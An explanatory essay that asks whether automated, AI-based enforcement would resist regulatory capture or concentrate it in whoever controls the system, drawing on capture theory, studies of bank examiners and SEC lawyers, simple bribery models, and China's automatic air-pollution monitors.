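# Would AI-based enforcement resist regulatory capture, or concentrate it in whoever controls the system?

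## What regulatory capture is and where it can enter an enforcement system

Regulatory capture occurs when the influence of a private or factional interest makes rules, or their enforcement, serve that interest at the public's expense. The best-known version of the idea is the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Later writers have blamed capture for bank failures, oil spills and mine explosions, sometimes with little evidence.

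Agencies now use software for part of their enforcement work. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, described machine-learning tools (programs that improve by training on data) at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets. The tools flag suspicious company filings and possible insider trading. The Environmental Protection Agency was experimenting with software that chooses which plants to inspect. Some people hope that a program would be harder to capture than an inspector because it has no financial or career interests. Others expect capture to continue under automation, but to shift to the few people who control the program. Judging between these views requires knowing where influence enters enforcement now, and how much of it there is.

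### Capture and ordinary lobbying

Companies talk to their regulators all the time, and a regulator that refused to listen would know less about the market it polices. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, distinguishes capture from this ordinary contact with a two-part test. The outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on policymakers through a particular mechanism. If a trade association persuades a securities regulator to drop a form that nobody reads, that is successful lobbying but not capture, because the public isn't harmed. If a regulator misses a fraud because it has too few staff, the public is harmed, but that isn't capture either unless the industry helped cause the shortage.

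Regulatory capture can distort enforcement even when the law itself is good. The examples that Wei and colleagues collected include agencies leaving rules unenforced against particular companies and enforcement that treats one group of firms differently from the rest.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition, under which an industry must repeatedly and intentionally push regulation away from the public interest. They say anyone alleging capture should define the public interest specifically enough for others to refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Profit from a rule is weak evidence of capture, since a sound rule may also benefit firms. One of their cautionary examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard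 Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney predicted that the new railroad commission would adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome and doesn't document any decision by the commission.

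The term "public interest" is hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, suggested that statutes passed by a legislature and upheld by the courts could serve as one measure of it. This suits enforcement fairly well, because one can check whether an agency applies existing law. It helps less with priorities, since statutes seldom specify which violations an agency should pursue first.

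Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with an entirely new policy and agency, and weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but leave a net gain. They suspect the weak form is fairly common. Their definition centres on the regulated industry, though they allow that a labour union or another organised interest could also capture a regulator. This wider reading is more useful for automated enforcement, because a ministry, a ruling party or a vendor (an outside company that supplies the enforcer's software, model or computing) may acquire the influence that a bank or a factory owner once had.

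### Routes of influence

The crudest route to capture is bribery. Leroy King headed the Antiguan commission responsible for supervising Allen Stanford's offshore bank, which turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. According to Central Banking's *Antiguan head regulator charged over Stanford*, the SEC accused King of taking thousands of dollars a month to ignore the scheme and pass Stanford confidential information about the SEC's investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Defendant Sentenced in $7 Billion Investment Fraud Scheme* reports that King later pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and conspiring to do so, and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

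The prospect of a job can influence regulators as money can. The movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, or their lawyers, is called the revolving door. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) cites the case of Peter Bresnan, a deputy director of the SEC's enforcement division who left for the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett in December 2007. Less than two years later, he notified the SEC that a client had retained him in connection with the SEC's suit against Bank of America. Such work is lawful. The rules bar former staff from matters in which they personally took a substantial part, and for two years require them to file a notice when they appear on others. The worry is that officials might soften a case in the hope of a job, and that they take their contacts with them when they leave.

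Regulators also depend on the firms they regulate for information. American banks file quarterly accounts, known as Call Reports, which supervisors rely on between visits. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found some evidence that banks' reported expenses, profits and bad loans began to shift in the two quarters before a tougher set of examiners arrived. Such window-dressing is a form of gaming, which means satisfying a measurement without meeting the purpose of the rule. Gaming amounts to capture only when a firm's control over information keeps the regulator from acting against the firm.

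Capture can also happen more subtly, through the people officials regularly deal with. According to an article in ProMarket, SEC lawyers deal with defence lawyers throughout an investigation but rarely meet the lawyers who bring private suits for investors, so they have ample chance to absorb the defence side's scepticism about such suits. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. In his account, also summarised in ProMarket, officials lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group or as higher in status, and may do so even when they have nothing material to gain.

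Political pressure can produce the same leniency. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, cite research by the economists Marc Quintyn and Michael Taylor, who found that politicians had interfered with supervision in almost all the systemic banking crises of the 1990s. The supervisors then held back from acting against weak banks, which grew weaker. Many countries have since given supervisors more independence from politicians, but Veltrop and de Haan point out that an agency free of political control is more exposed to influence from the industry.

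### One suspicious trade, from rule to sanction

An enforcement system is all the steps that turn a rule into a sanction, whether people or software carry them out. A control point is a step where someone can change the outcome. A controller is anyone who can change the system's objective, software, data supply or operation, or who can ignore its output.

Suppose a banker advising on a takeover tips off his brother-in-law, who buys options on the target company two days before the announcement and makes $200,000. Trading on such confidential information is illegal, but whether anyone pursues the case depends first on the *objective*, which is what the system is set to find or maximise. If the agency's leaders want to recover the largest possible sums, $200,000 may not be worth pursuing, whereas a small, simple case is ideal if they want a high count of violations. A controller who changes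 the objective can therefore spare the brother-in-law without knowing about him.

The next entry point is the *data*. The trade is visible only if the broker and the exchange report it, and it looks suspicious only if some record connects the two men. A missing data feed hides it from both investigators and programs. Another entry point is the *detection threshold*. Suppose a program scores each purchase from 0 to 100 for how far it departs from the account's usual pattern, and sends an alert for every score above 90. This purchase scores 92, so it produces an alert. If somebody had raised the threshold to 95, it would have produced none, and the trade would have gone through without any official deciding to let it go.

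Alerts and tips usually outnumber investigators, so *case selection* is also a control point. According to deHaan and colleagues, SEC staff handling accounting violations open informal inquiries into some leads, turn some of those into formal investigations, and then drop the matter or bring charges. The agency does not disclose whom it is investigating. The *decision* covers whom to charge, with what, and before whom. Trial lawyers can take a case to an administrative judge or a federal court, and can also refer it to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution. Of the civil accounting cases that deHaan and colleagues examined, 93% ended in settlement, so the sanction was usually negotiated.

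The last two control points are overrides and appeals. An *override* is the power to close the file, exempt a firm, disregard the alerts or switch the program off. An *appeal* lets the brother-in-law contest a sanction in court. It helps the investors on the other side of his trade much less, because they usually have nothing to appeal if the agency never brings the case.

| Control point | What software can take over | What stays with people |
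|---|---|---|
| Objective | Suggesting priorities from past results | Choosing what the system is for |
| Data | Collecting and matching records, spotting gaps | Deciding which records to demand; firms still supply them |
| Detection threshold | Scoring every trade | Setting and moving the cut-off |
| Case selection | Ranking alerts | Opening or dropping an investigation |
| Decision | Assembling evidence, proposing a penalty | Charging, settling, imposing the sanction |
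| Override | Logging each intervention | Stopping, exempting or ignoring |
| Appeal | Sorting and summarising files | Judging |

Software thus mainly replaces front-line officials, the inspectors, examiners, auditors and investigators who handle individual cases. It does the most in the middle of the chain and the least at the two ends. A 2020 American statute that Karanicolas quotes defines AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives", which presupposes that people set its goals. But the right-hand column can overstate how much people decide, because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful, as Karanicolas warns. An investigator who opens whatever the program ranks highest is in effect letting it select the cases.

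### The two positions

The case for automation begins with front-line decisions. Bribes, the prospect of a law firm partnership, and social contact with defence lawyers can influence a human examiner but not a program. A program applies the same threshold to large and small banks, in booms and recessions, unless someone has instructed it otherwise. If the agency keeps the code and a record of changes, an auditor can find out whether someone has. A human examiner's reasons for leniency may never be recorded.

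Those who doubt this point to the person who instructs the system. Someone who changes a threshold can spare every firm below it without accomplices on the staff, while a corrupt examiner can spare only the banks he visits. Inspectors sometimes refuse an improper order or leak it to a newspaper, and a program that simply carries out its settings removes that obstacle. Automation also leaves some of the old routes to capture open. Regulated firms still supply most of the data, and a program trained on past cases can inherit the outlook of the officials who chose them. A vendor may also gain control of the system without holding public office.

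Much of this disagreement is about how much capture enters through front-line officials and how much comes from above or through the data. Replacing those officials with software removes more capture if more of it enters through them. The alternative to software is an existing agency with its own record, and economists have measured part of that record for bank examiners and securities lawyers.

### How human enforcers behave

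The best-designed study, by Agarwal and colleagues, uses examinations of American banks from 1996 to 2010. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The bank is examined every 12 or 18 months, and a 1994 law meant to reduce duplication led state and federal examiners to take turns. Every examination ends in a CAMELS rating, a score from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble) for capital, management, liquidity and other aspects of the bank's health. Because the timetable is fixed in advance, neither side should systematically examine the bank at a worse time, so the researchers could compare how state and federal officials applied identical rules to the same bank.

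Federal examiners were clearly tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made most of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood that a bank would later be rated 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about saying that leniency caused these outcomes, because lenient examiners were not assigned to states at random. They also note that the ideal number of bank failures is not zero.

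The local economy was the most important reason state examiners were more lenient than federal ones. When state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between them widened by around half. States that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners were also more lenient. Measures of state corruption did not explain the gap. States whose examiners more often moved on to finance jobs were stricter, which appears to contradict the idea that the revolving door makes regulators lenient. That result is weaker than it looks, because Agarwal and colleagues used the same figure, drawn from online CVs, as a sign of examiners' quality in one test and of the revolving door in another, so it cannot separate the two. Their conclusions also changed between 2012, when the abstract of their draft listed capture by industry among the possible explanations, and 2013, when they reported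 no support for corruption.

Most of this leniency has not been shown to meet the two-part test for capture. An examiner who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs may do harm without any bank having influenced him. The finding still matters for automation, because a rating formula that ignored local unemployment would remove this leniency whatever its cause. Capture might explain why state examiners were more lenient towards larger banks, whose fees pay for more of the state's supervision. But larger banks are also harder to understand and employ more people, and the data do not show which of these factors explains the leniency.

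Veltrop and de Haan found evidence of a shared outlook in the Netherlands, where about half of the staff at the supervisory authorities had come from the financial industry. In their survey of supervisors at two institutions, those who had worked in finance identified more strongly with the sector, and stronger identification went with poorer performance as a supervisor. The link was weaker among those with a strong sense of belonging to the supervisory profession. The survey can't establish the direction of cause, but it measures identification with the industry, which a search for bribes or job offers would miss.

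To study the revolving door, deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data collection, 58% were still at the agency and 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers tested whether lawyers hoping for a job outside the agency went easy on defendants to please future employers or fought harder to show off their skill. They measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

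SEC lawyers who later left for law firms were generally no softer than their colleagues, and they won more damages in cases that produced any. Those who joined firms with a large practice defending clients against the SEC, where the temptation should be greatest, were tougher on all three measures. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile in the size of that practice was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% greater likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% greater likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. This may be because better lawyers both win more and get better job offers, though the results held after controlling for education, experience and the propensity to leave. On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who left for these firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff.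 *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, the version published in 2015, reached the same overall conclusion.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, accepted the findings but did not find them reassuring, as others had. Its investigator Michael Smallberg told The New York Times that he doubted a single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the SEC. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* is largely about what former staff do after they leave the agency, when they help companies counter investigations and soften penalties. The study by deHaan and colleagues covers only trial lawyers, not the agency's leadership, and mostly measures their conduct before they leave.

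The study also covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. The agency releases no data on people it investigated and did not charge, so a promising lead that a lawyer quietly let lapse would not appear among the 284 cases. DeHaan and colleagues checked for this kind of leniency indirectly. They reasoned that lawyers can hardly drop a case the press is following, so a lawyer inclined to leniency would have to show it in the charges instead. They found no sign of this in the heavily reported cases.

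## What capture theory predicts when one system replaces many officials

A firm may save a lot of money when an official quietly drops an investigation into it. Economists who study capture ask who would pay for such a favour, how much, and what would prevent the deal. Their main models date from 1971 to 2000 and concern human officials. The models still apply to software because they depend on who holds information that others lack, and automation changes who that is.

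### Why industries organise and the public does not

Stigler (1971) analyzed regulation in terms of supply and demand. Industries and occupations demand it because the state's powers can make them richer, and the political process allows relatively small groups to obtain it. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, although later writers identified the article with the idea.

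Stigler took part of his explanation from Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. When fewer people share a benefit, each has more at stake and more reason to act. Suppose lax checks on fuel pumps cost each of ten million drivers $3 a year and bring ten fuel companies $3 million each. A company can spend $500,000 on lobbyists and still make a large profit, but a driver won't give up an evening to save $3. The driver would also benefit if other drivers did the complaining.

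The economist Sam Peltzman broadened capture theory in 1976, after some consumer groups had become powerful. In his version, officials weigh competing interests and sometimes decide against business. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls the evidence of political distortion overwhelming, but disagrees that regulation is therefore always worse than the problem it addresses.

Software leaves the stakes of the fuel companies and the drivers as unequal as before, but it changes which people a company must influence. Stigler's theory explains little about those people. Later economists modelled the officials themselves.

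### Secret deals between a supervisor and a firm

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal version 1986), Tirole studied organisations with three levels. A principal at the top relies on a supervisor in the middle to find out what an agent at the bottom is doing. In regulation, the principal might be a legislature, the supervisor an agency and the agent a firm.

In one of Tirole's examples, a production engineer samples a worker's output and counts the faulty pieces. If every payment is in the open, the principal can get an honest count by paying the engineer a flat wage, since the engineer then gains nothing by lying. The principal can use the count to reward careful work. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer reports few faults, the worker collects the higher pay, and they share the gain. If the principal sees only that the pieces arrived,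 the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal would do better not to employ an engineer. Tirole notes that this extreme result disappears if the principal can observe something else related to quality, such as customers' returns, and make the engineer's pay depend on it.

Secret rewards are seldom cash, because a principal who discovers a cash payment can use it as evidence. A defence contractor that hires a former procurement official can say it wanted his talent. The two sides must also trust each other, since no court will enforce their deal, and trust grows when the same two people deal with each other for years.

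Tirole used this reasoning to explain why large organisations move supervisors between posts and hire outside consultants, which keeps relationships short. It also explains why they rely on impersonal rules, because a foreman who has no power to excuse an absence can't be bribed to excuse one. A principal who can observe the agent directly has good reason to bypass the supervisor. Automated enforcement combines the last two remedies, since it applies a fixed rule and can send its readings directly to the principal.

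Tirole warned that a new watchdog is not foolproof. He gave the example of special police units that check the police, and asked, "Who will take care of the caretakers?" He added that the top two levels of a hierarchy can also collude against the lowest, as police and courts might against a suspect. Similarly, a ministry and the people who run its software could collude against a firm that the minister dislikes.

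*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor at all, so no false report is needed. With an automatic monitor, the equivalent would be paying someone to leave it switched off.

### What an honest report costs

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, worked out how much a legislature must pay to keep an agency honest. In their model, the firm is a monopoly that is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. The legislature covers the firm's costs and pays its managers a fee for their effort in cutting them. The fee must be large enough to keep even an inefficient firm in business. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one, matching its costs with less effort and collecting the same fee. The firm's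 gain from doing this is Φ. If the legislature knew that the firm was efficient, it would lower the fee and Φ would be zero.

The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the firm's type. It can hand over the proof or say that it found nothing, but it can't forge proof. If the proof shows that the firm is efficient, the firm will pay up to Φ to keep it hidden.

Some of the value of a bribe is lost on the way. Giving the official a benefit worth $1 costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ reflects the legal risk, the official's scruples, and the fact that a favour such as an expensive dinner is worth less to him than its price in cash. Let s₁ be the official's pay when he hands over the proof and s₀ his pay when he reports nothing. Staying silent costs him s₁ − s₀, so the firm must spend (1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) to compensate him. The firm has no profitable deal to offer if

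(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ.

Extra pay comes out of taxes, so the legislature keeps it as low as it can. It sets s₀ at s*, the lowest income the official will accept, and makes s₁ just large enough:

s₁ = s* + Φ/(1 + λ).

The premium for honesty thus equals the firm's stake, Φ, discounted by the cost of secret transfers, λ. If Φ is $10 million and λ is 1, the premium is $5 million. If lawful job offers make influence cheaper and λ falls to 0.25, the premium rises to $8 million. Few agencies could pay an official that much for one finding.

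The legislature can instead reduce Φ. In the model, Φ = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δ), where e is the cost-cutting effort that the contract draws from an inefficient firm, ψ(e) is the burden of that effort on its managers, and Δ is the efficient firm's cost advantage. Suppose ψ(e) = e²/2 and Δ = 2. A contract that draws an effort of 6 gives Φ = 18 − 8 = 10, while an effort of 4 gives Φ = 8 − 2 = 6. The lower-effort contract cuts the premium from 5 to 3 when λ is 1, but the inefficient firm's costs stay higher and consumers pay higher prices.

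Capture can therefore do harm even when nobody pays a bribe. In the basic model, the legislature's best policy prevents all bribes, but the public bears the burden of the precautions. The firm loses too, because the legislature reduces the gain that would have paid for the bribe. Laffont and Tirole compare actual collusion to the tip of an iceberg, whose larger part below the water is the rules that organisations adopt to prevent it. The published article, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), reports the same main results.

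They also found that a group's power depends on whether it wants information hidden or revealed. The agency can only hide information, so a group can pay it only to stay silent. Residents who want a polluting factory to produce less may gain from that silence, because a badly informed legislature orders less output. Residents who want the factory to install cleaner equipment need the legislature to know the true cost, so they have no reason to pay the agency. Victims of lax enforcement are usually in this second position. For example, drivers who receive less fuel than they paid for want the shortfall revealed, so they would gain nothing by paying an inspector to hide it.

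### What shared data change

In this model, a firm bribes the official to keep information from the legislature. If a meter sends each reading to the agency, an outside auditor and the public at the same time, the official cannot withhold anything the meter records accurately. The firm then gains nothing from his silence about those readings, so he needs no premium for them.

Partial sharing also lowers the premium. Suppose the legislature has a probability π of learning the truth from a second copy of the data even if the official stays silent. The firm's expected gain from his silence is then (1 − π)Φ, and the premium falls to (1 − π)Φ/(1 + λ). With Φ at $10 million, λ at 1 and π at 0.8, the premium is $1 million instead of $5 million. Laffont and Tirole did not consider this case, but the result follows from their condition.

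Sharing the meter's readings matters more here than automating them. If the meter reports only to the agency's server, the server's administrator takes the inspector's place and may hold the readings of every firm in the country. The assumption that nobody can forge proof may also fail. An administrator who can edit the records can invent violations as well as hide them, and so can sell accusations to a firm's rivals or to a minister. Firms can also move their misconduct to places the meter doesn't measure.

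### A hundred inspectors or one controller

Laffont and Tirole's model treats the agency as a single decision-maker, so it can't show what happens when one system replaces many officials, but a simple invented example can. A fuel company has 100 stations whose pumps deliver slightly less fuel than customers pay for, and a different inspector checks each station. If enforcement fails everywhere, the company gains G = 100, in thousands of dollars. Each of the n = 100 inspectors controls G/n = 1 of that gain and costs b to corrupt, counting both the payment and the risk. The government then replaces the inspectors with electronic meters. One controller can suppress all the readings, and corrupting him costs B.

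The company will corrupt the inspectors if G/n is greater than b. It will corrupt the controller if G is greater than B.

| | Profit from corrupting all the inspectors | Profit from corrupting the controller | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly inspectors (b = 1.5), cheap controller (B = 20) | 100 − 150 = −50 | 100 − 20 = 80 | Makes capture pay |
| Cheap inspectors (b = 0.4), costly controller (B = 150) | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 150 = −50 | Stops capture |

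Corrupting all the inspectors costs nb, which is 150 in the top row and 40 in the bottom row. G must lie between nb and B for automation to change whether full capture is profitable. If both costs are below G, capture is profitable under either system, and automation changes only the price and who receives it. With b = 0.4 and B = 20, for instance, the company pays one person 20 instead of paying a hundred people 40 in total. If both costs are above G, the company bribes no one.

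Real inspectors differ in how much they cost to corrupt. Suppose each station is worth 1 to the company, and 30 inspectors cost 0.4 each while the other 70 cost 1.5. The company corrupts the 30 and makes a profit of 18, while enforcement survives at the other 70 stations. If one system replaces the inspectors, corrupting its controller gives the company all 100 stations.

Influence over the controller may also be worth more to a whole industry than to any one firm. A price of 150 deters a company that would gain 100, but ten such companies would gain 1,000 between them. They would then face Olson's problem again, because each would prefer the others to pay. A looser tolerance for every pump is hard to finance because it also benefits companies that paid nothing, though the controller can present it as a technical adjustment. A company can easily finance an exemption for itself, but its name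 will then appear in the system's records.

### What sets the controller's price

The costs b and B depend on how the system is run. Following the logic of the honesty condition, the controller's price can be written as

B = (1 + λ)(w + qF),

where w is the income he gives up by cheating, q is the probability of exposure and F is the penalty. Take λ = 1, w = 5 and F = 100. If the probability of exposure is 5%, B is 20. If it is 70%, B is 150. These are the two prices in the table, so a change in the risk of exposure alone can turn a controller who is worth corrupting into one who isn't. With G = 100, the switch comes at 45%.

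Much of that risk comes from colleagues. Suppose the head of a traditional agency orders 100 inspectors to ignore the faulty pumps, and each has an independent 1% chance of telling a newspaper. The probability that at least one tells is 63%. If changing the software takes only three engineers with the same 1% chance each, the probability is 3%. The formula then gives a price of about 137 for the head of the traditional agency and about 16 for the head of the automated one. An outside auditor who reads the change records could make up for the lost witnesses, but the records would help much less if only the controller's own staff could read them.

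The example also shows that a human agency already has a controller. Leroy King ran the Antiguan commission, so Allen Stanford had no need to win over its examiners one by one. A firm facing human enforcement will try to capture either the inspectors or their superior, whichever is easier. Automation removes the inspectors as a target, and may make the superior easier or harder to capture.

Other changes affect B through λ and w. Good pay that depends on honest work raises w. Lawful ways of rewarding the controller, such as a later consultancy, lower λ. Tirole's argument about long relationships suggests that an engineer who runs the same system for ten years will be easier to approach than an inspector who changes district every two years. If bribing one control point becomes expensive, bribes may also move to another, as happened in Madagascar's customs service.

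### Influence that nobody has to buy

The example covers only paid influence. Nothing suggests that payment explains the leniency of American state bank examiners or the industry sympathies of some Dutch supervisors. If 100 inspectors already share the industry's outlook, a company doesn't need to corrupt each of them, and nb overstates how well the human system resists capture.

A controller may also want the outcome for his own reasons. Suppose a minister values protecting an ally's company at v. He will protect it without payment if v is greater than w + qF. With the figures above and a 70% risk of exposure, v must exceed 75. But if the minister also controls the prosecutors, F may be close to zero, and v need only exceed 5. Higher pay does little to stop such a minister, and exposure helps only if someone outside his control can punish him.

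Laffont and Tirole mostly set this problem aside by assuming that the legislature wants what is best for society, an assumption they call an oversimplification but defend as a first step. It matters a great deal to the case for automation, because a benevolent legislature can only gain from better information and wider powers. They note that when no party is benevolent, it may be better to limit regulators' powers. In a companion paper subtitled *Regulatory Institutions*, they examined mistrust of regulators as a reason to narrow their mandates. In that model, watchdog groups can try to change a proposed rule at a public hearing, and the choice of mandate depends partly on how effective those groups are. Sending every reading to the top is therefore safest where outsiders can see and challenge what the people there do with it.

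### Splitting power between regulators

One way to limit a powerful controller is to divide its power among several regulators. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing tasks and sources of information among regulators can protect against capture even if none of them is benevolent, because each then has less discretion.

Splitting information between two regulators can lower the bribe that the legislature has to outbid. Suppose one regulator's silence is worth either 40 or 100 to a firm, depending on facts that only the second regulator knows. If the first regulator asks for 100, the firm may refuse, but it will always accept 40. A cautious regulator therefore asks for 40, and the legislature has to outbid only that amount. A single regulator who knew everything could ask for 100 whenever his silence was worth that much, so the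 legislature would then have to outbid 100.

Laffont and Martimort found that the result holds for different kinds of firm and different sequences of events, provided that the regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. It does not cover regulators who risk refusal to seek a larger bribe.

Whether capture is worthwhile depends as much on how the controllers' powers are combined as on how many controllers there are. Suppose the fuel company again stands to gain 100, and each of three controllers costs 40 to capture. The company must spend 120, more than it would gain, if hiding a violation takes all three, but only 40 if any one of them can hide it alone. Giving another official the power to close files therefore makes capture easier, while giving another body its own copy of the data makes it harder. Neither arrangement gives much protection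 if all three controllers answer to the same minister, who can instruct them together.

### Central and local capture

Automation often moves decisions from local offices to a national system. Americans have argued since the *Federalist Papers* of 1787 that local government is easier for vested interests to capture than national government. *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2000) tests the logic of that argument with a model of elections.

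In their model, two parties compete for voters, some of whom respond to policy and others to campaign spending. A lobby of rich citizens gives money to parties that adopt policies it likes. This adds ℓ × χ × G to the weight a party gives each rich citizen's welfare when choosing its policy. Here ℓ is the share of the rich who contribute, χ is how effectively campaign money wins votes, and G is the party's probability of winning (not the fuel company's gain). If ℓ is 0.5 and χ is 0.4, a party with an even chance of winning gives the rich an extra weight of 0.10. A party with a 90% chance gives them 0.18, because the lobby has more reason to invest in a likely winner.

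Capture is the same nationally and locally if the districts are identical in every respect, national elections are majoritarian, and voters are equally well informed and the rich equally well organised at both levels. Capture is worse locally if local voters know less or the local rich are better organised, which is the traditional argument. It is also worse locally if each district is a stronghold of one party but the national contest is close.

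Other conditions can make capture more likely at the national level. Local swings in opinion can make a dominant party less sure of winning a district than of winning the country, so the lobby gives it less money locally. National parties can also move campaign funds to districts where money buys the most votes, which tend to be unequal and have many uninformed voters. This makes national politicians more responsive to donors than politicians in more equal districts would be on their own.

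Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that theory alone can't settle whether local or national government is easier to capture. The little evidence they cited did not favour the traditional view that local government is easier to capture. In a Bangladeshi schooling programme that Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion studied, failures to reach the intended recipients were less severe at the local level.

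The model concerns elected governments rather than enforcement agencies, so it applies to automation only by analogy. In the model, if districts differ in inequality and each extra dollar of campaign spending wins fewer votes than the last, capture is lower nationally than in the most unequal districts but higher than in the most equal ones. By the same reasoning, a single national enforcement system could reduce capture where a local magnate controls the inspectors and increase it where inspectors had been independent.

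## Automatic air-pollution monitors in China

China provides some of the strongest evidence that automation can stop officials from hiding information. City governments used to report their own air-pollution figures to superiors who judged them partly on those figures. When automatic stations took over the reporting, recorded pollution rose by about a third.

The officials mostly falsified figures to advance their careers, not because a company had paid them, so this isn't capture in the usual sense. But polluters benefited too, since a city that can report clean air has less reason to penalise its factories.

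### From the sensor to the central government

In 2005 the central government began to evaluate city leaders partly on environmental goals (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*). Economic growth also counted towards promotion and often conflicted with those goals. Closing a steel mill would clean the air but reduce output, whereas a false reading would improve the city's record at almost no cost.

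The central government built a national network of automatic stations to get more reliable pollution figures. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) describes three phases. The first two covered 161 cities and mainly replaced manual monitors. The third covered the remaining 177 cities, where stations began transmitting on 1 January 2015. Each station draws in air, measures six pollutants and sends the readings to the central government in real time. A public website posts the readings every hour.

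City officials could therefore no longer change readings on their way from the instrument to Beijing. In Laffont and Tirole's model, this corresponds to removing the agency's option of staying silent. But at first the cities' environmental bureaus still operated and maintained the stations, so they kept physical access to the equipment.

### The jump in reported pollution

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues estimated how much pollution the cities had been hiding. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), they used news reports to find the exact date each of 123 cities automated its monitoring. The cities had 654 stations in total.

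The researchers used regression discontinuity, a method that compares readings just before a cut-off with readings just after it. For each station, they estimated the level of reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) on either side of the automation date, taking the weather into account. Suppose a station reports 100 micrograms per cubic metre just before the date and 135 just after it, in similar weather. Changing the monitoring system wouldn't make factories and cars emit a third more, so the earlier figure was probably too low. Cities also automated on different days, so it is hard to attribute the jumps to a single national event.

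Across the 654 comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after the switch to automatic monitoring and stayed higher. If officials had quickly found an equally effective way to cheat the new system, the readings would have fallen again. More than 70% of the cities showed an increase, so under-reporting was not confined to a few of them. The increase was statistically significant in 33 cities, and the average increase was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. An earlier working-paper version of the study found that under-reporting was worst in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

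Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held with different weather data and statistical controls. They also checked satellite measurements, which city officials can't alter, and found no jump in the full sample and only a negligible one in part of it, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

Automation also brought new equipment, and some of the jump could have occurred because the new instruments read higher than the old ones. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because new instruments should have raised readings by similar amounts everywhere, and the increases varied a great deal between cities.

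The false figures had probably harmed residents. After automation, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%. Greenstone and colleagues treat these searches as strong predictors of purchases and conclude that people had protected themselves too little because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

### More enforcement near the sensors

Accurate readings reduce pollution only if somebody acts on them. Axbard and Deng studied how city governments responded, using 55,000 enforcement records from the 177 cities in the last phase. Before 2015, a factory's chance of a penalty for air pollution did not depend on its distance from the future monitor site. Afterwards, the annual chance rose by 0.78 percentage points more for factories within 10 km of a monitor than for those farther away. That is a 60% increase on the average chance of 1.3%.

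The extra penalties were costly, such as fines, production suspensions and orders to upgrade equipment. Major polluters became more likely to receive all three in the same year. The monitors' effect was about half as large in rainy years, when rain washed some of the pollution out of the air, which suggests that officials were responding to the readings. Enforcement against water and solid-waste pollution did not change.

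Axbard and Deng found that the sensors helped the wider city, even though officials concentrated enforcement around them, which looks like gaming. Satellite measurements covering whole cities showed that each additional monitor reduced pollution by about 3%, and the typical city in the sample had around three monitors. This seems to have worked only where the mayor was young enough to have a good chance of promotion. Mayors acted on the sensors' information because their superiors controlled their careers.

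Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*. After automation, pollution within 3 km of a monitor fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. Their 2025 summary for policymakers, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, reports that the reduction across whole cities was small and statistically insignificant.

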